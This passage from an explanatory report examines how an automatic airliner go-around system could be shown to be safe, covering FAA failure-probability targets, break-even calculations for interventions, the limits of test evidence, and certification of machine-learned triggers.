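All the evidence also has to come from the same version of the system. Raising the trigger height by 50 feet strengthens the second claim by giving the go-around more room, but it weakens the third by causing more needless go-arounds. A manufacturer that tested recoveries with a high trigger and counted needless go-arounds with a low one could support each claim separately and still have an unsafe product.

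### The one-in-a-billion target

Regulators already have a method for the fifth claim. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the current US rule for airliner systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, which took effect that September. It sorts failures by how bad their effects would be, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that goes with the rule, attaches numbers:

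| Class | Effect | Roughly how often, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly some injuries | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | At most 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | More than one death, usually with the loss of the aircraft | At most 1 in a billion |

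The billion comes from some rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde. In the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from aircraft systems. That left an allowance of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally:

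1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

Under the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The FAA also won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

Suppose two height sensors each give a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. If their faults are independent, both will go wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, within the target of once in a billion. But if a shared cause, such as ice or a software error, makes both sensors fail this way once in 10 million hours, the real rate is a hundred times the target. Most of the work in such an analysis goes into finding shared causes, because multiplying the two rates is valid only if the faults are independent.

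### How bad is a missed recovery, and how bad is an unwanted one?

If an automatic go-around system failed and alerted the crew, they would be in the same position as the crew of an ordinary airliner today. Engineers would probably classify the failure as minor, or as major if crews had come to depend on the system.

An undetected failure is worse than a detected one, and it could go unnoticed for months because a recovery system does nothing on almost every flight. The FAA calls a hidden fault significant if it would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with some other failure or event, and a plunge during approach is arguably such an event. Manufacturers must remove these faults where practical, or else shorten the time they can stay hidden. When a catastrophe needs only two failures and one could be hidden, the FAA also caps the combined probability of the hidden ones at 1 in 1,000.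 A fault that develops once in 100,000 hours reaches that limit after 100 hours without a check, so the system would need to test itself often.

The FAA also advises that the reliability of a protective system should depend on how often the danger arises. If one approach in every 10 million flights would be fatal without the system, and the average flight lasts two hours, the danger arises once per 20 million hours. If a regulator held the combination of a fatal approach and a broken system to the one-in-a-billion target, the system could be out of action up to 2 per cent of the time. Preventing dangerous false activations would therefore be much harder than keeping the system available.

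An unwanted go-around at 500 feet in clear weather, with a working disconnect button, might be classed as minor or major. The same failure near the runway, with the nose rising and a startled pilot pushing against it, could kill everyone aboard. Engineers may count on the crew's response if it needs no exceptional skill or strength, but they must also work out what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. Under the guidance, manufacturers should now document the response times they assume. Congress required this in 2020, after Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds had proved wrong on the 737 MAX.

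The cautious choice would be to treat a false activation close to the ground as catastrophic until simulator tests showed otherwise. The system would then have to be designed so that a single stuck altimeter could never start a go-around.

The same rules require that pilots still be able to control an airliner, and flare it for landing on a runway or water, if all the engines fail. The NASA research version, which had no override, would presumably break that rule.

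These classes apply to failures. When a system works as designed but interrupts a pilot who would have landed safely, nothing has failed, so the one-in-a-billion target doesn't limit how often that happens. Nor does the target limit how often the system misses a dangerous approach that its designers never programmed it to recognise. A system could therefore meet every probability target and still do more harm than good.

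### When an intervention is worth making

Take all the times the system activates. Let *p* be the share in which the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, *r* the chance that a needed recovery succeeds, and *g* the chance that an unneeded one causes an accident. Out of *N* activations, the system prevents *N* × *p* × *r* accidents and causes *N* × (1 − *p*) × *g*. It helps if

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *g*.

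Needed recoveries that fail don't appear on the right-hand side, because those aircraft would have crashed anyway.

For a trigger that waits until the last moment, assume that one approach in a million would be fatal without help, that the computer detects 90 per cent of these, and that it also activates needlessly ten times per million approaches. That gives 0.9 needed activations and 10 unneeded ones, so

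*p* = 0.9 / 10.9 ≈ 8 per cent.

If 90 per cent of the needed recoveries succeed, the system prevents 0.81 crashes per million approaches. It does more good than harm if the ten needless go-arounds result in fewer than 0.81 accidents, so *g* must be below about 8 per cent.

All of these inputs are invented, and the first, one fatal approach per million flights, is too favourable to the system. Airlines make about 39 million flights a year, so that rate would mean about 39 such crashes annually, but they had only 51 accidents of every kind in 2025. One in 10 million, or about four crashes a year, is more realistic. The table shows how the limit on *g* changes if detection and recovery both stay at 90 per cent.

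| Otherwise fatal approaches per million | Needless activations per million | Share needed (*p*) | Highest acceptable *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.09% | 0.08% |

The limit falls about tenfold if fatal approaches are ten times rarer or needless activations are ten times more common. The recovery rate, *r*, matters less because it can't vary as much. Cutting it from 90 to 45 per cent only halves the limit.

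Accident counts suggest that *g* is small for ordinary go-arounds. Crews fly about one for every 340 approaches, which would be roughly 115,000 a year worldwide. Even if all 51 accidents in 2025 had happened during go-arounds, the risk would have been about 1 in 2,200, or 0.04 per cent, which is below every limit in the table. A go-around started at 80 feet without the crew asking for it is surely more dangerous than an ordinary one. In the third row, which is the most plausible, its risk could be almost 20 times this deliberately high estimate and the system would still do more good than harm.

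So the case for a last-moment trigger looks good if needless activations are that rare, but nobody has measured how often they would happen.

Breaking even would not satisfy a regulator, either. With the inputs in the first row and a *g* of 5 per cent, the system would prevent 0.81 crashes and cause 0.5 accidents per million approaches. It would save lives overall, but hardly any airline would buy it, because on 39 million flights a year it would also cause about 20 accidents to aircraft that were in no danger.

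### The same calculation at the gate

Published figures exist for some of the inputs needed to assess a trigger at the gate. Three per cent of approaches are unstable, and 3 per cent of those already end in a go-around. A computer that enforced the rule every time would therefore add 29,100 go-arounds per million approaches to the roughly 2,900 that crews now fly for all reasons. Worldwide, it would add more than 1.1 million a year.

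Blajev and Curtis note that an aircraft is more likely to go out of control per minute of a go-around than per minute of any other phase of flight. They conclude that crews should go around only when continuing would be riskier. If one in ten of the extra go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, the rate pilots report for go-arounds today, there would be about 2,900 such outcomes per million approaches.

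Very few of these interventions would be needed, since at most about 1 in 22,000 landings from an unstable approach ends in an accident. At that upper limit, if intervention prevented 90 per cent of those accidents, it would do more good than harm only if fewer than about 1 in 24,000 interventions caused an accident. If unstable approaches contributed to only a tenth of accidents, the limit would be nearer 1 in 240,000.

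Nobody has measured *g* precisely enough to compare it with those limits, but there is a way to avoid needing it. Let *U* be the number of accidents per million flights that follow unstable landings, and *G* the number that happen in go-arounds. Forcing crews to obey the rule would prevent 0.9 × *U*. It would also add 29,100 go-arounds to the present 2,900, or about 9.9 times as many again, so if the new ones were as risky as the old, it would add 9.9 × *G* accidents. The trigger helps if

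0.9 × *U* > 9.9 × *G*,

which means that unstable landings would have to cause at least 11 accidents for every one that go-arounds cause.

That ratio is demanding and may be too strict. A go-around from 500 feet after a warning is probably safer than the average go-around today, since many of those come as a surprise. If it were half as risky, a ratio of 5.5 would be enough. But the calculation counts all accidents equally. Many of the accidents that follow unstable landings are overruns and hard landings that people survive, while a stall during a go-around usually kills everyone on board. Counting deaths instead of accidents would raise the required ratio again.

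The surest way to improve the result is to intervene less often. If a tenth of unstable approaches carried nearly all the risk, and the computer could pick them out, it would force about 2,900 extra go-arounds instead of 29,100. For intervention to do more good than harm, unstable landings would then need to cause only slightly more accidents than go-arounds do. Blajev and Curtis thought the written rules might also be making crews go around from approaches with very low risk. They drafted looser criteria, and their reviewers asked for a trial with airlines before anyone adopted them.

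### How much can a clean test record prove?

If a system fails with probability *q* on each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *q* could be before such a clean record would have been surprising, meaning less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials with no failures, you can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. If one of the 300 trials fails, that limit rises to about 1.6 in 100 (4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials).

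This makes some parts of the safety case easy to test and others impossible:

| What the manufacturer wants to show | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 8% of needless go-arounds cause an accident | About 40 go-arounds |
| Fewer than 0.8% do | About 370 go-arounds |
| Fewer than 1 in 24,000 do, as a trigger at the gate requires | About 72,000 go-arounds |
| Fewer than 10 needless activations per million landings | 300,000 landings |
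| Less than one catastrophic fault per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

A manufacturer could run 370 simulator sessions, but nobody could arrange 72,000. Even 370 would need nearly as many crews, because a crew that has met one unexpected go-around will be ready for the next. At two hours a flight, the world's airliners together would take almost 40 years to fly 3 billion hours.

The formula also requires the trials to be a fair sample of real service. Ten thousand approaches to one long runway in calm weather provide very little evidence of how the system would perform on a short runway in gusts.

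### Simulation, proof and recorded flights

Simulation can test far more approaches than flight testing can. A computer can simulate a million over a weekend, with different weights, winds and engine delays, and can include the crashes that no test pilot would attempt. But a million successes show only that the simulated aircraft is safe. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model gets something important wrong, such as how slowly a worn engine responds, running another million approaches doesn't reduce that chance. Engineers can allow for known uncertainties by testing a range of values, and can compare the simulation with a few dozen real go-arounds.

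A formal proof covers every case. Engineers describe the software mathematically and prove that it can never do certain things, such as start a second go-around before the crew re-arm it or act on one sensor alone. Such a proof is realistic for an automatic recovery system because the part that decides when to take over can be quite simple, as it is in Auto GCAS, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof when the main autopilot changes.

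A proof can't show that the engineers chose the right property to prove. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. The A330 dived even though its computers followed their checking rule correctly, so proving that they followed it would not have prevented the dive.

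Recorded flights are the best source for the rate of needless activations, the most important number in the break-even calculation. Airlines already record their flights, so an engineer could run the trigger's software on the recordings, or install it with no connection to the controls, and note each time it would have acted. Because the system never intervenes, the recording also shows whether the aircraft landed safely without it. An airline with 200 aircraft, each flying four times a day, would collect almost 300,000 landings in a year. The engineers would have to set some recordings aside for testing, since a trigger tuned to avoid false alarms on one set of flights will look good on that set.

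The recordings would contain almost no real emergencies. If one approach in 10 million would otherwise be fatal, the same airline would expect one about every 34 years. Evidence that the computer recognises emergencies therefore has to come from simulation and from replaying old accidents. Crashes are also too rare for an airline to judge the system by counting them after fitting it. The airline would have to count warning signs, such as terrain alerts on approach, and assume that fewer of them mean fewer crashes.

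### What if pilots fly differently because of it?

The break-even calculation treats the number of dangerous approaches as fixed, but pilots might take less care if they expect the aircraft to recover automatically. A system that detects 90 per cent of the approaches that would otherwise be fatal, and recovers from 90 per cent of the ones it detects, prevents 81 per cent of the crashes and leaves 19 per cent. Dangerous approaches would have to become about five times as common (1 / 0.19 ≈ 5.3) to cancel the benefit. If the system prevented only half of the crashes, twice as many dangerous approaches would cancel the benefit.

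A fivefold increase seems unlikely. In the early F-16 study, only three of 15 test pilots expected the system to change how they flew. The bigger worry is that pilots might become less careful about dangers the system does not cover. The NASA prototype does not respond when an aircraft is too fast over the runway, so a crew who assumed it protected against bad approaches in general might accept a higher speed and run off the far end.

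A trigger at the gate could have the opposite effect, because an airline captain who knows that the aircraft will go around at 500 feet if its approach is unstable has a strong reason to slow down earlier. If that halved the number of unstable approaches, it would also roughly halve the number of forced go-arounds and make some landings safer without any intervention. An airline could look for either effect by comparing its flight data from before and after installation, especially the speeds and heights that the system doesn't check.

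### A trigger that learned from data

The NASA prototype predicts the aircraft's path with equations, so engineers can check each step. A machine-learned trigger would instead get its rule from thousands of recorded approaches, as SafeTeam's warning assistant did. It might detect combinations of speed, wind and control movements that no engineer would think to write down, but it would be much harder to certify.

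Engineers can trace each piece of code in ordinary aviation software back to a written requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing to the FAA on a draft standard by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this doesn't work for a learned model, because people can't directly understand its design or connect its details to what it is supposed to do. How much checking software needs depends on the harm it could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor.

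In guidance from March 2024, EASA, the EU regulator, says it will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B. Components that find patterns in unlabelled data can go no higher than D. Designers can often assign part of a conventional system a lower level because an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this inside learned components for now. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE also stops at level C, and covers only models that train on labelled examples and never change in service. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The two bodies had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due at the end of December.

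In Europe, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act in November 2025 by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance on more advanced automation, including systems that operate with no human present, and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The comment period closed in August.

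The United States has moved more slowly towards special rules. According to a presentation on the FAA (2024) roadmap for AI safety, one of its principles is to use as much existing regulation as possible. The presentation also distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports that the FAA prefers to work incrementally from individual uses. However, the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. At a 2024 FAA meeting, the NASA researcher Neogi (2024) was still asking what evidence would be enough to show that a learned component meets its requirements.

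Under either approach, the manufacturer of a learned go-around trigger would start with the same hazard assessment as for any other system. If a false activation near the ground is catastrophic, the trigger needs level A, which EASA will not yet accept for a learned component and the draft standard does not cover. If the manufacturer could show that the worst outcome was only major, perhaps by limiting the trigger to heights above 500 feet and making it very easy to cancel, the trigger would need level C and might have a route to approval.

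A system that uses machine learning would need evidence about its data as well as its software. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, suggests asking how developers chose and labelled their data, whether the data represent real operations, how the model behaves in rare cases, and how the operator will notice if performance gets worse. It would have been hard to show that the data for SafeTeam's model were representative, since the model did much worse on approaches recreated from another airline. This would be harder still for fatal approaches, which are so rare that a model would have to learn mostly from simulated ones, and the developers would have to show that the simulations were realistic. EASA also expects a workable way for pilots to override the system, and warns that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

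A manufacturer could avoid most of this by using the learned model only to warn the crew several miles out, when a wrong guess would do little harm, and leaving the decision to take control to a conventional calculation like NASA's. The model would then need approval only as a source of advice, though engineers would still have to consider whether a misleading "all is well" could lead a crew to continue.
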